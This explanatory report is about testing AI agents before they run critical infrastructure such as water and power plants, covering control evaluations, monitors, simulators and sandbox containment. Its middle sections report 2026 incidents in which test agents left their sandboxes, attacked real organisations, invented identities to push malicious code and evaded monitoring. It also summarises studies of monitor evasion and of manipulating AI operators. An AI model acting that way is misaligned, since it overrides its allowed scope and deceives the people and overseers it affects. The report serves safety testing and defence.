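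When a utility first puts an agent in a control room, it has no earlier conversations to replay, but it could try using records from somewhere else. The researchers tested a version of this idea with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. Tests with WildChat also identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is useful for outside researchers, but records of office work would resemble control-room work much less than earlier ChatGPT conversations resemble current ones.

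The company could also use its own operators' logs, which would record what people did when a pump failed but not what the agent would have seen, asked or tried. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts remain accurate when a model suddenly gains new abilities to act. Letting an agent operate valves for the first time would be that kind of change.

According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But any tool that would change something returns an invented response, so the tests don't cover delays, lasting changes to records, or how the bank's own systems react. Tests with equivalent gaps for an agent that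 controls pumps would miss most of what could go wrong physically.

Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If no failures appeared, the true rate could still be about 30 times higher than that, by the rule of three. OpenAI therefore uses the method alongside red-teaming and other searches for rare, severe failures.

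The grading may also become less reliable. To recognise a fabricated fact, for example, the grader looks for signs in the model's private reasoning that the model knew the statement was false. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### How much a single score depends on the test

Deployment simulation can draw on a representative sample of ordinary conversations. Testers of a monitor have no comparable sample of real attacks by AI agents, so they have to create the attacks themselves. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had produced them.

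Running more attacks of the same kind would make either figure more precise but would not show which was more accurate. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to demonstrate that test attacks represent the harm an agent might do in real use.

The water company should ask for separate results for each method of producing attacks, and plan around the worst one. The real risk could still be higher, because an attacker might try something that none of the testers did. If the vendor offers only one score, the company should at least find out who or what produced the attacks, and whether the vendor chose them before or after seeing how the monitor performed.

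Once the agent is at work, a vendor's predicted false alarm rate is much easier to check than its predicted miss rate. The agent does plenty of honest work, so the company can compare the number of false alarms with the vendor's prediction within a few weeks, but an attack that the monitor missed may leave nothing in the alarm records to count.

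## What do existing test environments leave out of critical infrastructure?

ControlArena uses "infrastructure" as software engineers usually do, to mean the servers and networks that applications run on. Its early PyPI page describes the main tasks as jobs that an employee of an AI company might give a coding agent. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its agent passed an "infrastructure" test even if nobody had tested it on anything resembling a pump or a power line.

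No public setting in ControlArena, LinuxArena, BashArena or Control OSWorld models a power grid, a water plant or a railway. The public environments in the LinuxArena documentation include a chat application, a vaccine trial, a file-indexing service, a workflow automation platform, and a program that records desktop activity to produce training data for AI agents.

### How a plant differs from a server

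Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure (*SoK*, 2026). They argue that AI-security researchers and infrastructure operators work under very different conditions. Researchers typically assume that they can repeat an experiment offline, control the conditions, inspect the model and draw a clear boundary around the system. Operators have to keep the service running, get few chances to test anything, and often buy AI from vendors who don't reveal how it works.

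Physical damage can remain after the mistake that caused it is corrected. If an agent closes a large valve too quickly, the resulting pressure wave can crack a water main, which stays cracked after the valve is reopened. In ControlArena, each run starts in a fresh sandbox, so no damage carries over. A score that only counts completed side tasks is also the same whether the harm would take a minute or months to repair.

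Some decisions also have deadlines that a language model can't meet. According to one study in the CSIRO review, infrastructure tasks with a limit of under 500 milliseconds need fast, fixed rules, with language models analysing only selected cases. A monitor that takes several seconds to read each action would have to let such an action through unread or hold it past the deadline. Holding a code change for a few minutes does little harm, but delaying an agent's attempt to shut down an overheating pump could destroy the pump.

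Much of the equipment in critical infrastructure is old, and operators can't shut it down at will. Thapa and colleagues cite evidence that energy and water companies can take systems offline only at limited times, and that older devices often lack standard data formats. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, built a practice power system for NATO's Locked Shields exercise partly to teach people to defend equipment that they can't simply reboot or patch. A safeguard that requires new software on every pump controller might do well in a test but be impossible to install.

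Operators rarely have complete information about their own systems. An agent in BashArena can open a file and see exactly what is in it, but a company that runs a local power grid measures only some points and estimates the rest. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated such a grid with demand forecasts that were typically off by about 30%. The company's records of its wiring can also be wrong.

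BashArena's scores also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes. But someone at the water company who has already dismissed eight false alarms in a day may well dismiss a ninth alarm that is real. Thapa and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which operators rely too much on an AI's advice and fail to step in when it is wrong.

Finally, existing test environments leave out failures that spread between systems. In one of the review's examples, a corrupted forecast of electricity demand leads to a wrong decision about generation, which triggers protective equipment and causes outages in several systems. Companies with no physical connection could also fail together if they used the same AI model. The evidence is thin. Thapa and colleagues found 23 sources on such failures, compared with 157 on new attack and defence capabilities. These counts show how much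 people have published, not how often the failures happen.

### A grid assistant with a corrupted document

The CSIRO review includes a scenario in which several of these problems occur together. A company that operates a transmission grid buys an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise its operators. The assistant consults engineering manuals, incident tickets and advisories from equipment vendors, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. During a stressful period, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation that seems consistent with procedure. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. The operation strains neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the same false information, which delays the recovery.

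Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to illustrate their five dimensions of risk:

- **Capability emergence:** AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities. Here it helps the attacker target the manipulation.
- **Infiltration pathways:** Attackers can get in through data, models and suppliers. Here they use a document that the assistant trusts.
- **Cross-system propagation:** The error spreads through shared data and connected equipment.
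- **Control authority:** The operator is officially in charge but can't judge the advice in the time available.
- **Response capacity:** The company is slow to diagnose the problem, and it's unclear whether the company or the vendor should act.

The assistant in this scenario gives bad advice because it relies on a false document, not because it is scheming. In a control evaluation, the agent itself is the attacker, so the company could not learn from a pass how the assistant and its safeguards would handle an outsider's lies.

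Control evaluations only partly cover the case where an attacker corrupts a company's documents and misleads an honest agent into causing harm. Some safeguards against a hostile agent would also stop this one because they block the action whatever the reason for it, such as a mechanical limit on how far a valve can open. But a monitor or human reviewer who checks the action against the corrupted documents could approve it. To test for this, a setting would have to give false information to the safeguards as well as the agent.

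### When the checker sees the same false readings

Power engineers have begun to test a safeguard that ignores the agent's reasons and calculates what its action would do to the grid. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is correctly formatted, so a format check would approve it. Rafy's program instead tries each command on a mathematical model of the grid and blocks any that would, for example, overload a line or cut off part of the network.

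Rafy's program ran on a standard test grid with 14 connection points. In 500 simulated attacks, a random generator that stood in for the AI agent proposed 421 unsafe actions. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 of them through, while Rafy's program let none through. The program took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, so it could meet deadlines that a language-model monitor would miss.

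The zero overstates the program's reliability because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them. When the real lines could carry 20% less power than the model assumed, the program approved about 30% of the unsafe actions. In that test, the company's figures overstated what its own lines could carry, but nobody had attacked the model.

Xia tested what happens when somebody falsifies the readings. Solar panels raise the voltage on a local grid, so the operator sometimes limits how much power they send out. In the simulation, an agent asks to relax the limits, and a checking program approves the request if it calculates that the voltage will stay within 5% of its normal level. Xia generated 1,654 requests, all close to the limit.

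With accurate readings, the program approved 3% of the unsafe requests. When an attacker falsified the readings from the solar panels, it approved 95%, even though it ran standard tests for bad data. The agent and the program relied on the same readings, so the program's approval was not an independent check. Two AI monitors would have this weakness too if both read the same corrupted manual.

Xia then had the program take readings from four household electricity meters, which the attacker did not control. The program approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but it also rejected 22% of the safe ones. An attacker who adapted to the new check got 87% of unsafe requests approved on a fresh set of cases, and still got 20% approved after Xia fixed the weakness this exposed. The meter readings also take minutes to collect, so they would not help with a decision that has to be made within a second.

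Even without an attacker, the original program approved 42% of the unsafe requests when the company's files listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases. The improved version, which also tried out part of each change before allowing the rest, still approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the company's records of which phase each meter was on contained the same errors.

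### Careful agents and compulsory checks

Xia also put three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in the agent's place. The models had access to the household meters and, without being instructed to, used them in 89% to 100% of episodes. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified solar readings pushed the voltage over the limit, whereas a simple script that trusted the readings approved every request. But the models were cautious and released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that the grid could safely have taken.

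A short note in the data that verification was not required weakened this habit of checking. With the note present, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When Xia made the check compulsory, it blocked all three approvals.

These agents were honest, so their good habits are little evidence of how an agent that wants to cause harm would behave. A script that never requested a check is a slightly better stand-in for a harmful agent, though it didn't try to deceive anyone. In 298 episodes, it caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary. When the check was compulsory, it caused none, but it also got no work done because the program blocked all its requests.

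Xia's study is the closest of these to a control evaluation of a physical system, because it measures useful work, safety and the effect of a safeguard together. But it covers only one grid and only single moments in time, and it includes no AI agent instructed to sabotage the grid.

### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could persuade a team of AI operators to put a simulated plant into an unsafe state. The team had five roles, including a senior operator with final authority and an independent safety adviser, all played by the same language model. Attackers sent up to ten messages, posing, for example, as managers or suppliers. If the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, the run ended and the attackers won.

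This scoring checks the effects of the agents' actions, as Redwood Research recommends for side tasks. It depends on the state of the plant and doesn't require a second model to judge whether a conversation was harmful.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four, so requiring all four models to agree on each action would have blocked every attack in the set. Lee and colleagues treat this as a best case, because a real attacker could adapt and the models might take too long to agree.

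Adding safeguards did not always help. In one configuration with all ten optional guardrails, adding the safety adviser reduced the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but raised it against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and Haiku's adviser approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority. Each percentage comes from about 72 sessions, and Lee and colleagues say that the largest differences need repeating. Even so, a utility that replaced the model behind its agents would have good reason to retest its safeguards.

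The ranking of the models also depended on the attacks. Haiku did best of the four in the replay. When the attackers wrote new messages for each model, they succeeded against Haiku in 37.5% of sessions and against GPT-5.4 mini in 23.7%.

The plant in NRT-Bench consists of text, with a fixed list of measurements, alarms and subsystems. Lee and colleagues say their results concern how AI teams behave under attack, not reactor physics. Fixed rules replace the human who approves important actions, so the tests can't show how a tired person would respond.

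### Real controllers connected to simulated processes

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and sends commands to equipment such as pumps and valves. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers to simulated physical processes, an arrangement engineers call "hardware in the loop". The real controllers behave as they would in a plant, without the risk of damaging one.

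The researchers gave AI agents network access to a controller and told them to cause a specified harmful condition. They tested each of five models on all four controllers and four processes, for 240 episodes in total. An episode counted as a success if the agent kept the process in the harmful condition for a set time. A program hidden from the agent judged this from independent records.

The agents succeeded in 75 episodes, or 31%, with at least one success for every combination of controller and process. In 98 episodes they never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62 they affected the process but could not sustain the harm. A test that stopped at the first accepted command, without simulating the physical process, would have counted many of these 62 as successful attacks, giving a much higher success rate.

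PLCBench measures capability. Its 31% result shows that a lack of ability no longer reliably prevents this kind of harm once an agent can reach a controller over the network. The agents had no legitimate work to do, and no monitor tried to stop them, so the 31% is not an undetected sabotage rate and doesn't estimate how often an agent would get past a utility's defences.

The study also shows how slowly such tests run. The 240 episodes took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each. At that speed, one controller would need about 170 years to complete the three million runs without a failure that would show a failure rate below one in a million. After each episode, the researchers also had to reset the controller and the process and verify that the reset had worked, which takes more effort than starting a new container.

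### Simulators without an adversary

Simulators that could make control settings more realistic already exist for power grids and water networks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses Grid2Op, a simulator in which overloads can cascade through the network. One of its grids has 59 transmission lines, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes EPANET, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, as the standard way to model water distribution networks. Other programs can control EPANET through Python, the language ControlArena is written in.

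Somebody could therefore build a water setting for ControlArena without starting from nothing. They would have to write the main tasks and side tasks, add alarms, faulty sensors and operators, and choose a simulator that can model the harm being tested. EPANET models gradual pressure changes but not the sudden pressure wave from a fast-closing valve, so a test that relied on it alone would miss a water main cracked by that wave.

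A digital twin adds live data to such a model, so it tracks the condition of a particular plant. This would make it more useful to the water company than a generic network, but Rafy's and Xia's results show that wrong records or readings can mislead everyone who relies on the twin.

Benchmarks for AI agents in power engineering mostly test competence. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) has agents search a 39-point grid for pairs of failures that would overload it. A hidden program recalculates the physics, so an agent can't score well just by writing a convincing report. But the agents study the grid without operating it. Similarly, GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, is an assistant for power system operators.

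Transport has a similar gap. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review, grouped autonomous-driving systems into 17 families. None came with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For traffic safety and incident management, most testing had taken place offline.

### Cyber ranges and physical testbeds

A cyber range is a practice network where people can carry out and defend against attacks. The one the SANS Institute built for the Locked Shields exercise has nearly 70 physical industrial devices, including controllers and operator workstations, alongside 100 virtual machines. The participants are mostly military staff. Tim Conway of SANS says the main lesson is how to keep infrastructure operating through a successful attack. Control evaluations rarely test this, because they usually end once the agent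 has caused the harm or the monitor has caught it, whereas a water company would have to keep supplying water after an attack.

Some ranges are beginning to include AI. ARIES, at the US energy laboratory NLR, combines physical equipment with simulation. Its researchers use it to study AI defences and AI attacks. Researchers have also built small physical water systems for security experiments. *ICSSPulse* (2026), a paper on security testing for industrial systems, cites two, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution.

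The most relevant project is Stormbreaker, which the U.S. Department of Energy announced in July 2026 in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*. It tests language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. Testers can change one part at a time, such as the instructions, tools or surroundings, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. The department says an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, lets utilities and vendors upload AI models and attack them.

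Stormbreaker could help the water company find out where an agent stops being reliable, which it could not learn from a single pass mark. The announcement describes tests of what AI can do for defenders and attackers, but it contains no results and describes no tests of whether safeguards would stop a utility's own agent from sabotaging its work.

### What a faithful setting would need

Thapa and colleagues call for test environments with old equipment, vendor-controlled components, operators' procedures, limited time to intervene and failures that can spread. They also propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful in practice, and control evaluations measure parts of two.

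Control evaluations test adversarial robustness against a hostile AI agent, while Thapa and colleagues want safeguards to withstand combinations of threats, such as corrupted data, an insider and physical tampering all at once.

Existing test environments also leave out the time from detection to containment, which includes checking the alarm, deciding what to do, doing it and confirming that it worked. Suppose an agent leaves a pump running and a tank will overflow in ten minutes. A monitor detects this within five seconds, but an operator takes fifteen minutes to review the alarm. A test that only checks whether the alarm came before the overflow would count this as a success, even though the tank would still overflow.

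The remaining criteria depend heavily on the company and the vendor. Explanations have to help an operator decide whether to trust, override or disconnect the AI, and a suspicion score alone is not enough for that. The company must know where its models and data came from, be able to reverse a bad update, and have a practised plan for incidents that includes how to run the plant by hand. Thapa and colleagues derived these criteria from their reading and have not tested whether meeting them prevents accidents, but each one corresponds to something that could go wrong in their grid scenario.

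The table compares what a faithful setting would need with what the public control settings and the nearest physical or simulated alternatives supply.

| A faithful setting would need | Public control settings | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A physical process that responds to the agent | None; the agent changes software and data | Grid2Op, EPANET and the simulated processes in PLCBench |
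| Harms ranked by how hard they are to repair | Mostly a yes-or-no score for each side task | Xia separates larger voltage violations from smaller ones |
| Deadlines set by the process | Limits on the number of steps | PLCBench runs on real controllers in real time |
| Old equipment that operators can't easily stop or patch | Servers that testers can replace after each run | Nearly 70 physical devices at Locked Shields |
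| Missing, noisy or false readings | Mostly accurate information from tools | Xia's grid, with falsified readings and faulty records |
| Operators who are busy, tired or too trusting | Reviewers who always recognise an attack | People at Locked Shields; fixed approval rules in NRT-Bench |
| Failures that spread to other systems | Connected services within one environment | Cascading overloads within one grid in Grid2Op |
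| Outsiders who deceive an honest agent | Not the purpose of these settings | Lee and colleagues' attacks on AI operators |
| A hostile agent with real work to do and safeguards to get past | Yes, for software work | None of the alternatives combines all three |

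## How can realistic tests be run without harming real systems?

The more realistic a test is, the more ways the agent has to do damage. Suppose the water company wants to know whether an agent could misuse the connection that a pump supplier uses for remote maintenance. The testers can't find out whether an attack would work if they leave the connection out, but if they use the real one, an attack that works in the test also succeeds against the supplier.

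Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, argues for accepting some risk to real systems in *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026). Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. AISI warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) that, without adequate safeguards, tests of agents that can run any code could put critical systems at risk. In the summer of 2026, several tests did affect real systems.

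### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been trying to measure the models' maximum hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the incident on 24 July.

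The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

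Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get further into a security company's infrastructure. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

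These incidents were rare, involving six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran BashArena's 637 tasks once would have about a 97% chance of seeing no incident, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that a test environment is secure. Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first review had overlooked.

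Problems were much more common in a test at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer on an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

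AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself, and AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July through general network monitoring.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, but it did not protect people outside AISI. A water company could make the same mistake if it protected its own network from a test agent but left its suppliers exposed.

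The internet connection also let one run influence another. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Such influence can invalidate a test's statistics even if it causes no harm, because the rule of three assumes independent runs. A fresh sandbox for each run doesn't guarantee independence if the agents can all reach the same outside website.

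People disagree about what the incidents reveal about AI. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises that people had asked the systems to hack and had given them the means to do it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is more worried that the agents repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised, and that similar behaviour appeared at several developers. On either view, a control evaluation needs strong containment because its testers instruct the agent to cause harm.

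Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the incidents' common failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told the magazine. Live monitoring would probably have made AISI's incident much shorter, but it would have had to block the first harmful action to prevent it entirely.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, about two months after the incident. AISI made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

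- **Internet access:** Testers now have to justify it for each test. AISI had already been using detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and it extended them to its cyber tests.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor built for the purpose watches each test and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design:** Testers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task has a legitimate solution.

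The last check addresses one cause of the incident. In some runs, a setup mistake had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted systems. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar rules that Anthropic set for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A cyber test has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it gets out.

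Anthropic now also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open by mistake. A model that believes it has no access might explain away signs that it has reached a real system, as Mythos 5 did in one of the incidents at Irregular.

OpenAI also stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules.

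### Keeping the test separate from its containment

Control evaluations also need barriers that are separate from the safeguards under test, because those safeguards may fail. BashArena's monitor missed 26% of attacks. If a monitor like that were the only barrier between the agent and a real pump, about one attack in four would reach the pump. The separate barriers must work whatever the agent intends, so physically disconnecting the test environment from real equipment is better than adding a second AI model.

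Testers should monitor the boundary of the test, which is easier than judging what the agent does inside it. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in a hacking test, since the agent is supposed to be attacking something. If no traffic should cross the boundary, any that does is a reason to stop the run. Testers should count these stopped runs separately, because the safeguard under test neither caught the attack nor clearly missed it.

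Monitors that have to interpret an agent's behaviour are less dependable. AISI's December 2026 *Technical primer* describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as not yet well understood.

### Australia's guidance for testers

On 12 November, Australia's cyber agency published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, that test what AI can do in cyber security or plan to use it for cyber defence. It focuses on tests in which agents can run code, hold login details or reach networks, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. A control evaluation at a water company would usually meet at least one of these conditions, even if the agent's normal job was scheduling maintenance.

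The agency recommends threat modelling, which means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. The water company would have to check, for example, whether any account in the test also works at the plant. Old service accounts are easy to forget, particularly if a contractor set them up.

Testers should also keep permissions narrow and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. If a password expires when the run ends, a later agent that finds it can't use it. This kind of reuse is a realistic concern. In AISI's test, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public.

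The guidance also calls for rehearsing emergency shutdown. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, which is reasonably fast for a research organisation. If a test agent could reach a real pump, an hour could be far too long. If a tank could overflow in ten minutes, for example, the person on duty would need a shutdown switch they could use without first finding the test team.

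The agency warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Both are especially weak in a control evaluation, where the testers may have instructed or trained the agent to get past safeguards. Telling the agent which systems it may attack is still sensible, since most models will probably comply, but the test must stay safe even if the agent ignores this.

### Real commands in a sandbox

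ControlArena usually lets the agent run real commands on sandboxed computers. If the agent disables a log, the log actually stops, and the scorer can check that it did. The results don't depend on anyone's guess about how the software would respond, and the testers can delete the sandbox afterwards.

The surroundings are much less realistic, because a sandbox with no outside connections has no supplier to contact, no maintenance portal and no colleague in another department. Testers can imitate these, but they have to know in advance which ones the agent will need. If a missing service makes the main task impossible, the agent may look for another way to finish it.

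Sandboxes also need testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its isolated environments, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026). The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. Few water companies could afford a similar exercise, so they should keep a test sandbox on machines with no route to the plant in case it fails.

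### An isolated replica

A replica copies an organisation's actual network, with the same software versions, permissions and connections between systems. This makes it much better than a generic ControlArena setting for finding weaknesses that exist only at that organisation. A generic setting can't reveal, for example, that the organisation's reporting server also has permission to change pump schedules.

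AISI's Zero Energy test network is realistic in a different way. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it imitates a company network whose design had gone through a security review, and AISI planted no route for an attacker. Both Astra models still solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary good security on a company network is therefore a poor way to confine a hostile agent as capable as these models, and a replica needs stronger separation from the live plant than two office departments need from each other.

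The names used in a test can also lead an agent to attack real systems. One of Irregular's tests used a made-up company name that happened to match a real website, and in a small number of runs the models attacked that site. In a faithful replica of a water company, nearly every name and address would match something real. If the replica were connected to the outside, the agent might not be able to distinguish it from the company's real systems.

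The testers can reduce this risk by changing the names, addresses and passwords, but every change makes the replica a little less faithful. They should change the passwords in any case. It is probably better to keep the real addresses and remove every route to the outside, because configuration mistakes often involve addresses and the test should be able to find those mistakes.

A replica may also reveal information about the company. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and part of the institute's research history, despite AISI's countermeasures. AISI warned that agents could include sensitive information in the requests they send to outside services. A copy of a plant's network would give the agent far more to disclose. The model also usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the company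 should settle what the vendor may keep before it sends anything.

### A model in place of the outside world

In a full simulation, another model makes up the responses of computers, websites and people, and the agent's commands never run, so testers can study behaviour that would be unacceptable to try on real people. AISI's earlier work with Petri used this approach.

AISI used this method on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes how AISI again used Petri, giving the model cyber challenges like those in the earlier incidents. AISI switched off the filters that normally block unauthorised hacking, because it wanted to know what Astra would attempt without them.

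The UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated open-source projects, where it created fake identities and submitted malicious code. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out attacks of this kind, which reach their victims through software or services they trust, in 29.2% of the simulations. Its rate of unauthorised attacks was higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Because the projects were simulated, AISI found a serious problem before release without real volunteers having to catch the malicious code.

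The 29.2% is harder to interpret because it comes from a propensity test in which AISI had removed a safeguard, so it doesn't predict how often the released product would attack anyone. Astra may also have known that nothing was real, as it usually did in the exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues simulated, and this could have biased the result in either direction. The result still matters, because a model can mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July.

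Simulation also lets researchers study the causes of harmful behaviour through comparisons that would be irresponsible to run on the live internet. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat, then tested it in simulated versions of the 2026 incidents. The model attacked simulated companies and tried to get around monitoring. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations, which suggests that rewarding cheating in training can contribute to such behaviour.

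However, a simulation can't show whether an attack would work on real computers, because a language model generates the computers' responses. It might make up a password that the real system would never reveal, or reject a command that the real system would accept. These errors also affect forecasts of behaviour. To simulate a pump, testers should use a program such as EPANET for the physics and a language model only for messages and documents, since a language model could easily report a pressure that doesn't follow from the valve settings.

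### When the replica shares something with the plant

Many utilities would struggle to build a completely separate replica. The replica might use the same login service as the plant, receive updates from the same supplier, or store its backups on the same server. The supplier's cloud may be the most difficult case, because an agent that changes a setting in a shared account could affect both the replica and the plant even if no cable connects them.

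A hostile agent should not run in such a replica. The company can divide the test among the three methods instead, according to what it wants to know:

| Question | Suitable method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Would the monitor catch the agent disabling security logs? | Real commands in a sandbox with no outside connections | Whether the company's own servers have other openings |
| Could the agent get from the office network to the pump controls? | A replica, after removing every shared connection | Whether the replica still matches the plant |
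| Would the agent deceive a supplier if its work got stuck? | Full simulation | How a real supplier would respond |
| Could a change at the supplier reach the pumps? | A replica with an imitation of the supplier's service | Whether the imitation behaves like the real service |

The company would normally start with full simulation, the safest of the three. Simulation can show which outsiders an agent is likely to involve, and this would help the company decide which imitations to build. It could then put real controllers in the replica, as Zhou and colleagues did in PLCBench, and connect them to simulated pumps.

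Simple programs that return recorded responses can imitate a supplier's service well enough for routine jobs such as checking for updates. A language model can answer requests that have no recorded response, provided that the testers check its answers for facts the real service would not give. Some attacks will depend on details of the service that only the supplier knows, and the supplier would have to test for those on its own isolated copy.

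The company should test the separation before it introduces a hostile agent. Its engineers can disconnect the plant's side of every known link, then look for any remaining traffic from the replica. They should repeat the check whenever either system changes, because a supplier's technician could undo the separation by reconnecting a maintenance line, even for an afternoon.

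## What do governments ask of AI before it enters critical infrastructure?

Most government guidance on AI in critical infrastructure is voluntary. The European Union has binding rules, but they cover only some of the AI a utility might use and don't apply to infrastructure until December 2027. Neither the guidance nor the rules require a control evaluation, though a recommendation from May 2026 comes close.

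### Advice for operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their December 2025 guide with other US agencies and partners from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, check that they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies state that the guide does not "create policies, impose requirements" or "mandate actions".

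Government agencies want operators to test AI in stages. Operators should start on equipment set aside for testing, where simple tests reveal problems quickly, and then move to more realistic systems that are not in service, including real controllers connected to simulated processes, as in PLCBench. They should put the AI into a live plant only after these tests, and the agencies describe even this step as further testing.

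After installation, operators should log the system's inputs and outputs and keep attacking it to look for weaknesses. The logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that nobody confuses them with a person's. Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur, because when real problems are rare, most alarms may be false.

The guide includes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The one risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. A real assessment would need numbers for both false alarms and missed failures, since a missed failure could be much more expensive than an early replacement.

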